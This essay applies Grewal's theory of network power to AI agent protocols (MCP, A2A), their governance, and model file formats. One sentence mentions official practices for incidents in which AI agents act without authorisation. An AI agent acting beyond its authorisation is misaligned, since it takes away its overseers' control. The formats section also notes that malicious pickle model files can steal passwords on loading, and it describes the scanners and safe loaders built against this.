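# Grewal's theory of network power and the setting of AI standards

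## How a shared standard gains power over its users

In political theory, network power is the pull that a shared way of doing things, such as a language, a file format or a set of trade rules, exerts on people as more of them adopt it. David Singh Grewal, an American scholar of law and politics, introduced the term in the 2003 article *Network Power and Globalization* and developed it in the 2008 book *Network Power: The Social Dynamics of Globalization*. His cases came from globalization and included the English language, the gold standard and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The idea is not limited to these cases, and it may also apply to the standards that AI companies now share, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to outside tools.

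Grewal began with a dispute about globalization. One side, often represented by the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, sees people gaining new freedom to trade and collaborate across borders. The other, which includes the writer Naomi Klein, sees something closer to a new empire. Grewal (2008), in a talk on his book *Network Power*, pointed out that both sides describe the same acts. When someone abroad learns English or a government joins the WTO, one observer sees freedom and another sees the opposite. Guzzini (2009), in a review of the book, sharpens the paradox by noting that many of those who try to get into global arrangements also complain of being dominated by them.

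### Standards, networks and reasons for joining

A standard, in Grewal's sense, is a shared norm or practice that lets people coordinate. A network is the group of people or organisations joined by their use of one standard. English speakers form a network, as do WTO members.

*Network Power*, an encyclopedia entry by Shepard (2017), explains that those two networks rest on different kinds of standard. English is a mediating standard, which means that it is itself the means by which people interact. Such a standard can spread without gatekeepers, because anyone who learns it can use it. The WTO's rules are a membership standard, which determines whom a group admits and so has gatekeepers who can set terms and turn applicants away. A state that wants to join the WTO must accept its agreements on goods, services and intellectual property all together, which is why *Network Power and Globalization*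 treats them as one complex standard.

People adopt a standard for intrinsic reasons when they want it for its own qualities, and for extrinsic reasons when they want to reach the people who already use it. For example, a person might learn English to read its poetry, but most people learn it to communicate with others who speak it.

The two kinds of reason are harder to separate in the case of the WTO, and Grewal's argument relies on the organisation's history. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, needed a consensus to adopt a judgment against a member, so a country could join without changing its own policies much. The WTO, founded in 1995, reversed the rule, so that a judgment stands unless there is a consensus against it. Membership became more demanding, yet almost every non-member was still trying to join. Meanwhile the members kept failing to agree on anything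 new, and the Doha Round of trade talks collapsed several times. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *David Singh Grewal on Network Power* (2009), Grewal takes this combination as a sign that states were joining for access to markets and not because they admired the rules. The evidence is suggestive, but a government could consistently approve of the existing agreements and still dislike the proposed extension.

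### From first users to inevitability

A standard's power starts with what economists call network effects, in which each new user makes the standard more valuable to everyone else who might use it. Much of the effect depends on what people expect others to do. Grewal uses an informal survey in which the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to find a friend they had lost in Manhattan and could not contact. Most named the information booth at Grand Central Station, and most said they would go at noon. The station is handsome and central, but so are other places. People go there because they expect others to, and someone who decided alone to wait at a corner of Central Park would miss their friend.

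Newcomers then join for extrinsic reasons. Someone choosing a second language, or a word processor for a document going to a stranger overseas, first considers what the other person is likely to use. Each such choice enlarges the bigger network and gives the next newcomer a stronger reason to join it.

The alternatives then fade, even if no one attacks them. Each person who leaves a smaller network, or never joins it, makes it a little less useful to those who remain, until even people who prefer the smaller standard can do very little with it. This second half of the process distinguishes network power from the familiar economics of standards, in which a standard can grow more valuable without displacing anything. Grewal's term covers cases where a standard's growth also removes the options people had been choosing among.

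Finally, the standard may pass what Grewal calls the threshold of inevitability, the level of adoption beyond which it will become dominant even without its original sponsor. English spread first with British imperial power and later with American wealth and Hollywood. But once most learners pick it up from non-native speakers to talk to other non-native speakers, it no longer depends on either country. In Grewal's example, businesspeople from India and China would go on speaking English to each other even if the United States sank into the sea. Latin is a precedent, since it stayed in use for many centuries after Rome fell. Grewal calls his forecast about English speculative, and he doubts that every standard can reach this threshold.

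### Free but not voluntary

Countries join the WTO and adults take English lessons without being ordered to, so Grewal calls these choices free. But he denies that they are voluntary, because by the time people make them, no acceptable alternative is left. The earlier article makes the same point when it calls many of the choices behind globalization "only formally free". It cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's essay on whether poor workers who take hazardous jobs are forced to take them. In both cases, people pick the best option from a set that somebody else, or nobody in particular, has narrowed.

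Guzzini summarises Grewal's position as conscious choice without consent, whereas Grewal says outright that consent drives the process. The two statements are compatible because people agree to join a standard but had no say over which standard became the one worth joining.

Historians of the British Empire distinguish formal empire, where one society openly rules another, from informal empire, where nobody gives orders but one side has far poorer options than the other. Grewal wanted an account of power that fits informal empire. In *Network Power and Global Standardization*, Grewal (2005) writes that the rise of a single standard "can be experienced as coercive", which is a narrower claim than saying that standards coerce people. The theory explains this real experience without assuming that anyone is giving orders.

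Even when no one forces people to adopt a standard, some can gain from it or deliberately set its terms. Grewal's example of such gain is Microsoft, whose unelected owners acquired great influence over other people's working days. An example of deliberate planning is the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a treaty that the rich countries of the OECD negotiated from 1995 until it collapsed amid protests in 1998. Some negotiators said they had limited the talks to rich countries to reach a "high-standards" agreement. Poorer countries were to join later, one at a time, on terms already fixed, and their need for capital would have made refusal very difficult. In another interview, Policy Innovations' *Networks Power Globalization* (2008), Grewal calls it wrong to use network power to make a standard dominant in this way.

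### A worked example

The numbers that follow are not Grewal's. They describe an invented case, which makes it possible to see exactly when a worse standard wins.

Suppose 1,000 people each use one of two standards, A or B. A has an intrinsic value of 6 and B of 10, and each fellow user adds 0.01. If A has *n* users, a newcomer gets

- from A: 6 + 0.01*n*
- from B: 10 + 0.01(1,000 − *n*)

A is worth more to the newcomer than B once *n* is greater than 700. With 650 users on A, the newcomer gets 12.5 from A and 13.5 from B, and chooses B. With 750, the newcomer gets 13.5 from A and 12.5 from B, and chooses A despite thinking B a much better standard. If the existing users share these values and can switch too, 700 is a tipping point, above which everyone gradually moves to A. Although each person chooses sensibly, they all end up with a result they rank lower, because a newcomer then gets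 16 from A but would have got 20 from B if everyone had used it.

If people on one standard can deal with people on the other through some kind of translation, which gives each side half the value of the other's network, A needs more than 900 users to attract the newcomer, up from 700. In general, if translation preserves a share *c* of the value, the newcomer chooses A only when it has more than 500 + 200/(1 − *c*) users. At *c* = 0.6 this threshold reaches 1,000, the total number of users, so at 60% or more a newcomer who prefers B never chooses A.

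The example is crude, because tastes differ and the thousandth user probably adds less value than the tenth. It also doesn't settle what counts as "acceptable", which Grewal left to judgment. When everyone else is on A, a holdout on B still gets 10, but someone has to judge whether 10 is enough to live with. How voluntary the choice is depends largely on how much of a standard's value comes from other people using it. A word processor that nobody else uses can still produce a letter, but a language that nobody else speaks is almost useless, so a choice between that language and English is much less voluntary.

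### What loosens the hold

Grewal names three properties that determine how open a network is. Compatibility is how far people can take part using a different standard. Availability is how easily newcomers can adopt the standard and join. Malleability is how easily users can deliberately revise the standard. Shepard applies compatibility to trade, writing that a more compatible WTO would offer applicants alternative terms suited to their circumstances, whereas the actual WTO has every member sign the same package. The WTO also has low malleability, since a single powerful country or bloc can block a new agreement.

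Availability, compatibility and malleability do not all work in the same direction, however. Guzzini reports that on Grewal's account a standard crowds out its rivals when it is widely accessible but neither flexible nor easily compatible with others, so high availability is part of what makes a standard dominant. In the invented case, if fees or study take 2 off the value of joining A, A needs 800 users to attract a newcomer who prefers B. Without that burden, it needs 700. Easy entry spares people the harm of exclusion but also draws more of them in. Malleability has a similar effect. If users can revise A until its intrinsic value is 9, the value of using A rises from 16 to 19, but A then needs only 550 users to attract the same newcomer. Availability and malleability are still worth having because they make dominance easier to bear, but only compatibility keeps B in use.

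In the radio interview, Grewal also suggests clauses that let a country opt out of an international rule for a time, perhaps at a price, and come back later. This is close to compatibility. He argues that lock-in may be efficient today but still prevent people from finding out whether another arrangement would work better.

Grewal thinks design alone is not enough, because someone has to want the more open design and have the authority to impose it. Network power builds up as people and countries make separate decisions, and they cannot undo it in the same way. He therefore argues for organised politics, and gives the revival of Hebrew as an example. No individual had much reason to start speaking a language that had no everyday speakers, but it came back because a group committed collectively to learning it.

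The invented case shows why it matters how many people leave together. When everyone uses A, a person who leaves alone drops from about 16 to 10, while a bloc of more than 600 is better off at once. Members of a bloc of just over 300 would at first get only about 13 each. If the bloc can hold them to that temporary loss, it can still bring the change about, because its departure leaves A with fewer than 700 users, who then have reason to follow. Scattered individuals usually can't hold one another to such a loss, but a school system or a law can.

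Grewal judges a dominant standard by who loses and who gains from it, and by whether it is eroding identities and cultures that people value. He does not want politics to break up every such standard. When a standard does badly on these tests, he thinks states can act fairly well at home, through regulation, and tolerably well with each other, if negotiations are open and everyone affected takes part from the start. He is least hopeful about the transnational sphere, where languages and habits cross borders and no political body is in charge.

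An audience member at Grewal's 2008 talk doubted his remedy of collective action. The questioner said governments had already intervened in banking, through mortgage lending and international capital rules, and everyone could see the bad results. Grewal, who was discussing Keynes, granted that such schemes assume competent and honest administrators, which not every country has. This concession also applies to his own proposal, since collective action may be unwise even if nothing else can dislodge a standard.

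### Objections

Guzzini, a professor of government at Uppsala University, admires the book's range but finds its picture of human action too thin. Grewal treats adoption as a choice, but much of what people do is habit, as the sociologists Max Weber and Pierre Bourdieu stressed, and a person acting from habit weighs neither intrinsic nor extrinsic reasons. This seems right, and children learning their first language are an obvious example. The objection hurts the theory less than it might seem, because habit also keeps people where they are, so a dominant standard should be even harder to displace than a model of deliberate choice predicts. But it does undermine attempts to infer people's motives from their behaviour, since a large and growing network may contain many members who never compared it with an alternative.

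Guzzini's other complaint concerns methodological individualism, the view that social facts can be explained as the sum of individual decisions. Grewal considers his analysis compatible with this view, because the desire to cooperate with others ultimately drives network power. Guzzini replies that people can decide consciously while following a rule they are unaware of, and the rule then explains their action better than their reasons do. He also notes that Grewal took much of his conception of power from the political theorist Steven Lukes but did not answer Lukes's criticisms of individualism. The invented case has this problem because it fixes the values 6 and 10 in advance. People who grow up with A may come to regard its way of doing things as simply what good work looks like, and their 6 becomes an 8 or a 10. The dominant standard would then have changed the preferences by which they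 judge it. The step-by-step mechanism allows for this change but does not explain it, and a critic could fairly call the shaping of preferences the deeper form of power.

Another listener at the 2008 talk doubted that the alternatives disappear at all. He said people add English to the languages they already speak. A Frenchman may speak French at the office, Breton with his mother and English with clients in Berlin, and no one imagines the Japanese giving up Japanese. Grewal agreed about Japanese, and agreed that a universal second language might even protect smaller mother tongues. But he asked who pays for people to learn the extra languages. The Frenchman had been taught two languages well, presumably at public expense. Grewal contrasted him with a Brazilian whose parents are Yanomamö, an indigenous people of the Amazon, and who now lives in a shantytown. That person needs Portuguese immediately,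 so keeping up Yanomamö becomes a luxury, and he or she may never be able to learn English.

The listener had found a real limit to the theory, and Grewal's reply shows where it lies. Speaking two languages is a form of compatibility, and the weaker standard survives only where people can manage both. Whether a dominant standard eliminates its rivals or is used in addition to them therefore depends on how hard it is to use both, which varies among people in the same network.

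Wong (2009), in *David Singh Grewal's Network Power*, a review essay in the *German Law Journal*, makes the bluntest criticism, which is that little in the theory is new. She calls it a "pedestrian observation" that pressure to conform grows with the number of people who conform. She also objects that Grewal discusses the established theorists of power at length but neglects theorists of networks, passing over Manuel Castells and giving too little room to Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Guzzini also finds none of the ideas really new on its own, though he considers their combination the book's main achievement. The two reviewers have a strong case about the separate parts. Network effects came from economics and tacit coordination from Schelling, and Weber had already written about arrangements that enable people and trap them. But a familiar observation can still have consequences that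 people overlook, and the one that matters here is that users may not have been free to refuse a standard even if they all consented to it. Wong's better question is how this power "precisely" works, because unless the theory specifies how large or how incompatible a network must be, it can explain almost any success after the event.

Castells took up the concept in 2011. According to Shepard, he treated network power as one of four kinds of power and ranked another first, the power to set a network's goals and connect it with other networks. Nobody appears to have applied Grewal's theory to AI standards by name, but the closest work makes related arguments in other terms. Donahoe and Komaitis (2026) argue in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* that the protocols connecting AI systems increasingly determine where power lies and who can exit. Srivastava and Bullock (2024),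 in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, divide the power that governments and companies draw from AI into instrumental, structural and discursive kinds.

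## The protocols that connect AI agents to tools

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as searching a company's files or arranging a meeting. It can do little without connections to other software, and developers used to build each connection separately. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free set of rules that gives these connections a common format.

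A company that wants agents to use its service runs a small program, the MCP server, which holds a list of tools such as "search messages" or "create event", with a description of each. An AI application contains an MCP client, which fetches the list and passes it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the request to the server in the standard format, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

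Any MCP client can use any MCP server, so developers have less software to write. Without a common format, they must write 1,000 connections for 10 applications to reach 100 services. With MCP, they need 110 pieces of software, one for each application and each service. An eleventh application needs one more piece instead of 100.

The main writers on MCP do not use Grewal's vocabulary, but MCP is a mediating standard by his definitions. Clients and servers interact through it, and newcomers can use it without anyone's permission.

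### How MCP spread

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, began supporting MCP in its products in March 2025. By August there were well over 5,000 MCP servers, according to *Protocols and Power*, a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025). On 9 December Anthropic gave the protocol to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025), published that day, reported 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, the ready-made code for building clients and servers.

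Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, compare agent protocols with internet protocols. They cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers in February 2026 and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of host computers.

These figures measure different things. A potential server may not be an active one, so the count did not necessarily grow sevenfold in two months. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Still, every measure indicates very fast growth, and MCP is a de facto standard because no law or formal standards body required its adoption.

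Some reasons for adopting MCP would hold even if few others adopted it. It is free, and a developer who wants to connect one application to a dozen of the company's own databases saves some work by using a single format. But most of the saving in the example above depends on whether others have adopted the protocol too, because servers and clients are useless without each other. Each new application gives service owners a stronger reason to run a server, and each new server makes the protocol more attractive to developers of other applications. Bucknall and colleagues call these network effects, and in Grewal's terms they are extrinsic reasons.

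OpenAI's decision to support MCP is probably the best evidence for them. The company had already tried to build its own platform, first with plugins and then with its GPT Store. Moure and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP when they were "faced with rapid adoption by third-party developers". OpenAI's engineers may also have thought MCP was well designed, but a company rarely adopts a competitor's standard for that reason alone.

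Organisations that join the foundation give similar reasons. In the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), a Visa executive mentions interoperability and building infrastructure that lets agents trade at scale. Wells Fargo's representative also hopes to contribute to industry standards, and so to influence the network as well as gain access to it. These are press statements, and joining the foundation is different from using MCP.

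Developers kept adopting MCP while researchers were publishing one security problem after another, and Moure and colleagues think ordinary code may be more efficient for repeated, routine work. Adoption despite these defects suggests that developers may have extrinsic reasons for using MCP. Grewal drew a similar inference about the World Trade Organization from the fact that states kept joining it without seeming to admire it. However, developers could be accepting MCP's defects for the sake of convenience, which is an intrinsic reason, and this weakens the inference.

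### Agent2Agent and the protocol it absorbed

MCP connects agents to tools. IBM launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 to connect agents to each other, and Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) for the same purpose a month later. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and gives the first agent a task, without a person arranging the exchange.

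The two projects competed for only a few months. In *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, Blair and Segal (2025) announced on 29 August that ACP would merge into A2A. Blair worked on ACP at IBM and Segal on A2A at Google. The ACP team would wind down active development and contribute its technology to A2A, and Blair would join A2A's steering committee alongside representatives of Google and six other companies.

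ACP and A2A did the same job and only A2A remains, so this is the eclipse of an alternative. In Grewal's account, though, a smaller network loses its members one at a time until it is no longer worth using, whereas here the sponsors agreed on a single standard before users had much chance to choose between the two. Expectations, rather than gradual desertion, seem to have ended ACP. IBM offered ACP's users a migration guide and an adapter that makes agents built with its BeeAI framework work with A2A. This compatibility is limited, since it helps people move to the larger network but does little to sustain the smaller one.

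Developers, by contrast, can use A2A alongside MCP, and those who adopt one have no less reason to adopt the other. The Agentic AI Foundation already housed MCP when A2A joined it in August 2026. Its *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) assigns the two to separate layers, with MCP linking agents to tools and A2A linking agents to other agents. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* describes the same split. Huawei, for example, uses A2A to let its phone assistant pass tasks to agents inside other apps, and those agents can still use MCP to reach their own tools.

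The move to one foundation looks like a division of labour for now, but the boundary between the protocols could shift. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, explains that an MCP server can now accept a long job and give the client a reference for checking on it later. This is close to one agent delegating work to another. If the protocols' functions keep converging, many developers may need only one protocol, and the companies that run the foundation would have a large say in which one.

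### How open the network is

MCP scores high on availability because anyone can use the protocol without paying or asking permission, and official kits exist for all the major programming languages. However, the services behind MCP servers can still limit access. An agent can read someone's Slack messages only if Slack's owner provides an interface for it, and Moure and colleagues report that Slack, Reddit and Meta have all restricted outside access. A newcomer can therefore join the MCP network easily but still be unable to reach some of the most useful data.

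MCP is also fairly compatible with older methods. Many MCP servers are a layer on top of an interface that the service already had, so a company can offer MCP and still support direct connections. Such a company is like the bilingual Frenchman in the discussion of Grewal's talk, except that running two interfaces takes a software company much less effort than learning a language takes a person. It is harder to say how MCP would fare beside a rival protocol for tools, because none of similar size exists.

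Malleability is more complicated. MCP's maintainers revise the protocol regularly, whereas the WTO's members find it hard to agree on new rules. The July 2026 version was the largest revision since the launch. It made the protocol easier to run on a large scale, tightened its authorisation rules and let optional extensions develop on their own schedule. It also required at least twelve months between announcing that a feature is obsolete and removing it. McCaffrey, one of the core maintainers, presents this as a guarantee for companies that need what they build today to keep working, but it also means that a bad feature must stay for at least a year after it is declared obsolete.

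Changing the specification is also easier than changing the software people run. In March 2025 MCP gained an optional method for authorisation, the step that determines what a client may access. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement it correctly, and in one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the servers tested had some flaw in their implementation. The November 2025 specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

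In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed another weakness, which servers inherit from the official kits. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of the affected type from starting until its author updated it. Anthropic replied that the protocol was not at fault and that application developers should provide the safeguards. Whether or not Anthropic was right, the fix would have been much less disruptive with 500 servers in the world than with tens of thousands.

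Bucknall and colleagues expect such problems to grow, because similar problems grew on the internet. Engineers had standardised encrypted web connections by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use them by default. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, dates from 1998 but serves only about half of users. In both cases early adopters bore costs while the benefit depended on others following. Bucknall and colleagues say they have shown only that the conditions for such a security deficit exist, not that MCP already has one.

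### Who controls MCP

A standard that people find hard to leave gives influence to whoever can revise it. Anthropic gave MCP to a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects. Anthropic co-founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, the gift would help keep MCP neutral and community-driven, while the protocol's governance model would "remain unchanged".

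Bucknall and colleagues found that this governance concentrates authority in very few people. Two lead maintainers have the final say over MCP. They hold the position for life unless they leave it, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed. Six core maintainers under them decide technical questions. Outsiders can contribute code and rise to more junior roles, but they cannot remove the people at the top. All of MCP's leaders currently work for the foundation's eight platinum members.

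The foundation's platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter allows no more than eight. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects, and one to the technical committee. The gold members, who include Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo, share one seat on the board, and the silver and associate members have none. The foundation announced the gold memberships of those three companies in August 2026, when it had 247 member organisations in all.

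For the first three years, any platinum member that contributed a founding project can also veto changes to the charter, an increase in the cap or the admission of another project. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each have this veto, so any one of them could have kept Google's A2A out.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, has no formal members, and anyone can take part. Each year it draws ten active contributors at random, and they appoint people to most of the leading positions, usually for two years. Twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader, while MCP's users have no way to remove one. In practice the IETF is less open than these rules suggest, because companies pay employees to take part full-time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the draft standards from 2010 to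 2019.

Other young bodies under the Linux Foundation may be a fairer comparison for a two-year-old project than an institution that has had four decades to develop. The PyTorch Foundation, which looks after a widely used tool for building AI models, has no cap on platinum members and gives its silver members board seats. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer without a fixed term, but a large enough majority of the core maintainers can remove that person.

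Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing this authority, and they accept that a small group might improve security faster than a large one. Their concern is legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected have a say and can hold leaders to account. They do not argue in Grewal's terms, but they come close when they write that whoever defines the specification has significant power "without any formalised authority". Grewal's network power, however, is the pull of the standard itself, which would exist even if MCP's users elected its maintainers. Users would then have a say in the standard but would still be locked into it.

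### Leaving or copying the project

A natural reply is that dissatisfied contributors can leave MCP and work on something else. MCP's code is open, so they can also copy it and develop it in another direction, which programmers call forking. If the maintainers know this, they have a reason to behave well.

Bucknall and colleagues answer that a competitor to MCP is probably infeasible, because too many people already use it and the companies that might pay for an alternative already support MCP through the foundation. They add that the argument covers only contributors, although many other people will be affected if MCP becomes critical infrastructure.

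The history they tell offers some support. In the 1980s the internet's protocols had an official rival, the Open Systems Interconnection model, backed by the European Community, IBM and other large organisations. By the early 1990s many of the committees writing its standards were coordinating by email that ran over the protocols they meant to replace. But network effects were only part of the reason the rival failed. It was also extremely complex, because its designers had to reconcile so many interests, and developers struggled to make it work.

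In Grewal's theory, forking has limits because copying the code does not copy the network. If the fork still works with existing servers, its users lose nothing, but its developers can make only changes that are compatible with those servers. If they make an incompatible change, such as dropping the old authorisation method, the fork can no longer connect to servers that depend on it. Developers are therefore most free to use a fork for changes that require no coordination.

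Leaving is also harder for some than for others. In the invented case of standards A and B, anyone who left alone lost heavily, while a large bloc could bring everyone else with it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could form such a bloc because together they run several of the most popular clients, but a small software company could not. The threat to leave therefore mainly protects those who already have seats on the board.

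Even so, refusing MCP is easier than refusing to learn English. A developer can still write direct connections, as everyone did before November 2024, and AI agents can now write much of that code. This is an acceptable alternative for a product that uses five services, but probably not for one that must work with whatever services its customers use. By Grewal's test, adopting MCP is voluntary for the first developer and hardly voluntary for the second. MCP may even have passed the threshold of inevitability, since so many large companies now support it that it could plausibly survive without Anthropic, but two years is a short record to judge from.

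### The case that open protocols disperse power

Moure and colleagues see MCP as a defence against monopoly. They argue that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will try to keep customers by holding on to their context (the files, messages and past conversations that make an assistant useful). People will hesitate to leave a chatbot that holds their history. If every application can reach the same services through MCP, a small company can compete without building hundreds of connections, and customers can change models without losing access to their tools.

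Moure and colleagues' argument is strong and compatible with Grewal's. MCP can weaken each model company's hold on its customers while all the companies become more dependent on MCP. The web similarly let millions of people publish without permission and made it almost impossible to publish any other way. The two accounts disagree mainly about how much the dependence matters. If the protocol stays simple and neutral, Moure and colleagues are right to worry more about the companies that use it.

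Email and the web run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate both email and browsers, as earlier work from the Asimov's Addendum project points out. The project's follow-up article, *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, compares the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with Android, which is open source but reaches most people tied to Google's own services. AI companies now run whole agents on their own servers, where their own search and file tools can respond faster than outside tools reached through MCP. Developers would then drift towards the company's tools even if nobody changed the standard. The article concludes that ownership of a standard "often matters less than adoption", which fits Grewal's view that a standard gains power as more people use it.

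Memory is the hardest part of the problem. MCP could carry a user's conversation history from one assistant to another, but only if the company holding it agrees to release it. OpenAI did not give developers access to ChatGPT's memories in 2025, even with the user's consent. In December 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion announced an alliance to help people move data between agents. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达、微软、OpenAI组建AI智能体联盟，推动跨平台数据互通* (2026), a Chinese news report, the companies promise in an open letter to support existing standards more, but say that conversation histories and memories can reasonably stay on one platform to protect privacy. The privacy concern is real because these records can be very intimate, but they are also what Moure and colleagues think would lock users in.

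### The public response

Grewal thought that only organised politics could loosen a dominant standard. The US government has so far chosen to help the industry build its standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical guidance, launched an initiative on AI agents. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, sets out plans to support industry-led standards, protocols led by open-source communities, and research on agent security and identity. It also refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so the aim is partly to make American standards the ones other countries will have to adopt.

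Under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will write voluntary guidelines and look for barriers that stop agent protocols from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects. In Grewal's terms, the search for barriers could improve compatibility, the only one of his three properties that keeps alternatives in use, but the plan would not change who governs MCP.

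The agency's later work has concentrated on identity, meaning how a service can know which agent it is dealing with and whom that agent is acting for. In August, Fisher argued in *Back to the Future* (2026) that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The NIST centre behind the initiative has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October it joined two security agencies, NSA and CISA, in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act without authorisation (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). These practices deal more with training and testing agents than with the protocols that connect them.

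Governments can have more influence through their own purchasing. The US government required federal websites to support encrypted connections by the end of 2016, and Bucknall and colleagues count this among the changes that made encryption normal on the web. They suggest that government agencies and large companies could require verified servers for critical uses of MCP. An agency that did so would act as one of Grewal's blocs, large enough to make a safer practice worthwhile for everyone else, though the same eight companies would still run the foundation.

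## The formats in which models are stored and called

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set by training, and a large model has billions of them. A model file stores the weights in tables called tensors, along with each tensor's name, its shape and the number of bits per weight. A program can't use the file unless it is written to read that layout, so whoever saves a model and whoever loads it need a common format. Such a format is a mediating standard, like MCP.

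Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts over 3 million of them, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Its users mostly exchange them in a few formats, including pickle, safetensors, GGUF and ONNX.

### Four file formats

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when someone opens the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the format's spread to convenience and to its use by popular libraries such as PyTorch, the main toolkit for building models. But the instructions can call almost any Python function, so a malicious model can steal passwords as soon as someone loads it. Hugging Face scans pickle files for malicious code, though *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the scanner wrongly flagged a quarter of 706 harmless models.

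Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a model's weights without any instructions that a computer could run. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a simple file, with a short header that lists the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. The file also loads quickly, because a program can read the weights straight from disk.

GGUF is the format that the program llama.cpp uses to run models on ordinary computers. Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in an evening in March 2023 to run a language model on a laptop. GGUF followed that August. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Llamas on the Web* that llama.cpp supports many kinds of quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits.

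Facebook and Microsoft launched ONNX in 2017 to move models between libraries. An ONNX file records the model's calculations as well as its weights, so a program can run the model without the library that produced it.

| Format | Who controls it now | Recent count on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Python's core developers | 9.3% of popular repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 (Qin and colleagues) |
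| Safetensors | The Linux Foundation, since April 2026 | No consistent figure |
| GGUF | Gerganov's team, which joined Hugging Face in February 2026 | 177,691 models in May 2026, about 7% (Levine and colleagues) |
| ONNX | A Linux Foundation project | 41,632 models in May 2026, about 1.5% (Levine and colleagues) |

The last two percentages use the total of 2.7 million models that *PickleFuzzer* (2026) gives for April. The ONNX figure is a minimum because it counts only models that one browser program can run. Counts for safetensors vary widely. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) puts the number at over 700,000, which would have been roughly two-fifths of all models at the time. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives a share of 6.6% among models released with weights. Hugging Face itself wrote of "tens of thousands"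 in April 2026. The counting methods must differ, and none of these figures is very reliable.

Control is more concentrated than it appears from the table. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work on safetensors, although the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code. Gerganov's team still spends all its time maintaining llama.cpp, as Hugging Face promised in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), but the team is now part of Hugging Face, which runs the largest model-sharing site.

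### Why safetensors spread

Pickle looked entrenched in 2023, when by one estimate 80% of open models used it, even though security researchers had been publicising its dangers since 2011. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9% of the repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and more than a fifth of the repositories had no other format.

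Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories, so their figure of 9.3% doesn't measure a decline from 44.9%. It does suggest that most people who publish a popular model today avoid pickle. Under Grewal's theory, we would expect the opposite, since a large network should pull hardest on newcomers.

Hugging Face built safetensors as a safer alternative, but safety explains less well why other people adopted it. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, examined 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. They found 418 updates that added safetensors files. In 95.7% of these, the owner had accepted a file from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool.

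Anyone can ask the tool to convert someone else's public model to safetensors, and the owner can then accept the new file or ignore it. Across about 35,000 repositories, owners accepted 13.9% of the tool's requests and left 83.5% open. Many owners had probably stopped maintaining their models, but if fear of malicious code had driven the switch to safetensors, more of them would surely have accepted. One developer who favoured the format wrote that much faster loading mattered more than the precaution.

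Safetensors became Hugging Face's default format in 2023, so people who released new models after that may have used it without thinking about safety or about reaching other users. Guzzini accused Grewal of neglecting this kind of habit. The default probably also explains why most updates made without the conversion tool came after November 2023.

PyTorch's developers tried to repair pickle instead of replacing it. In 2022 they introduced a safe loader, which runs only instructions from an approved list, and two years later they made it the default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained a model the safe loader would reject. Flair, a library for analysing text, switches the safe loader off so that its models keep working. In Grewal's terms, pickle has low malleability, because nobody can make it safe without cutting off some of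 its users.

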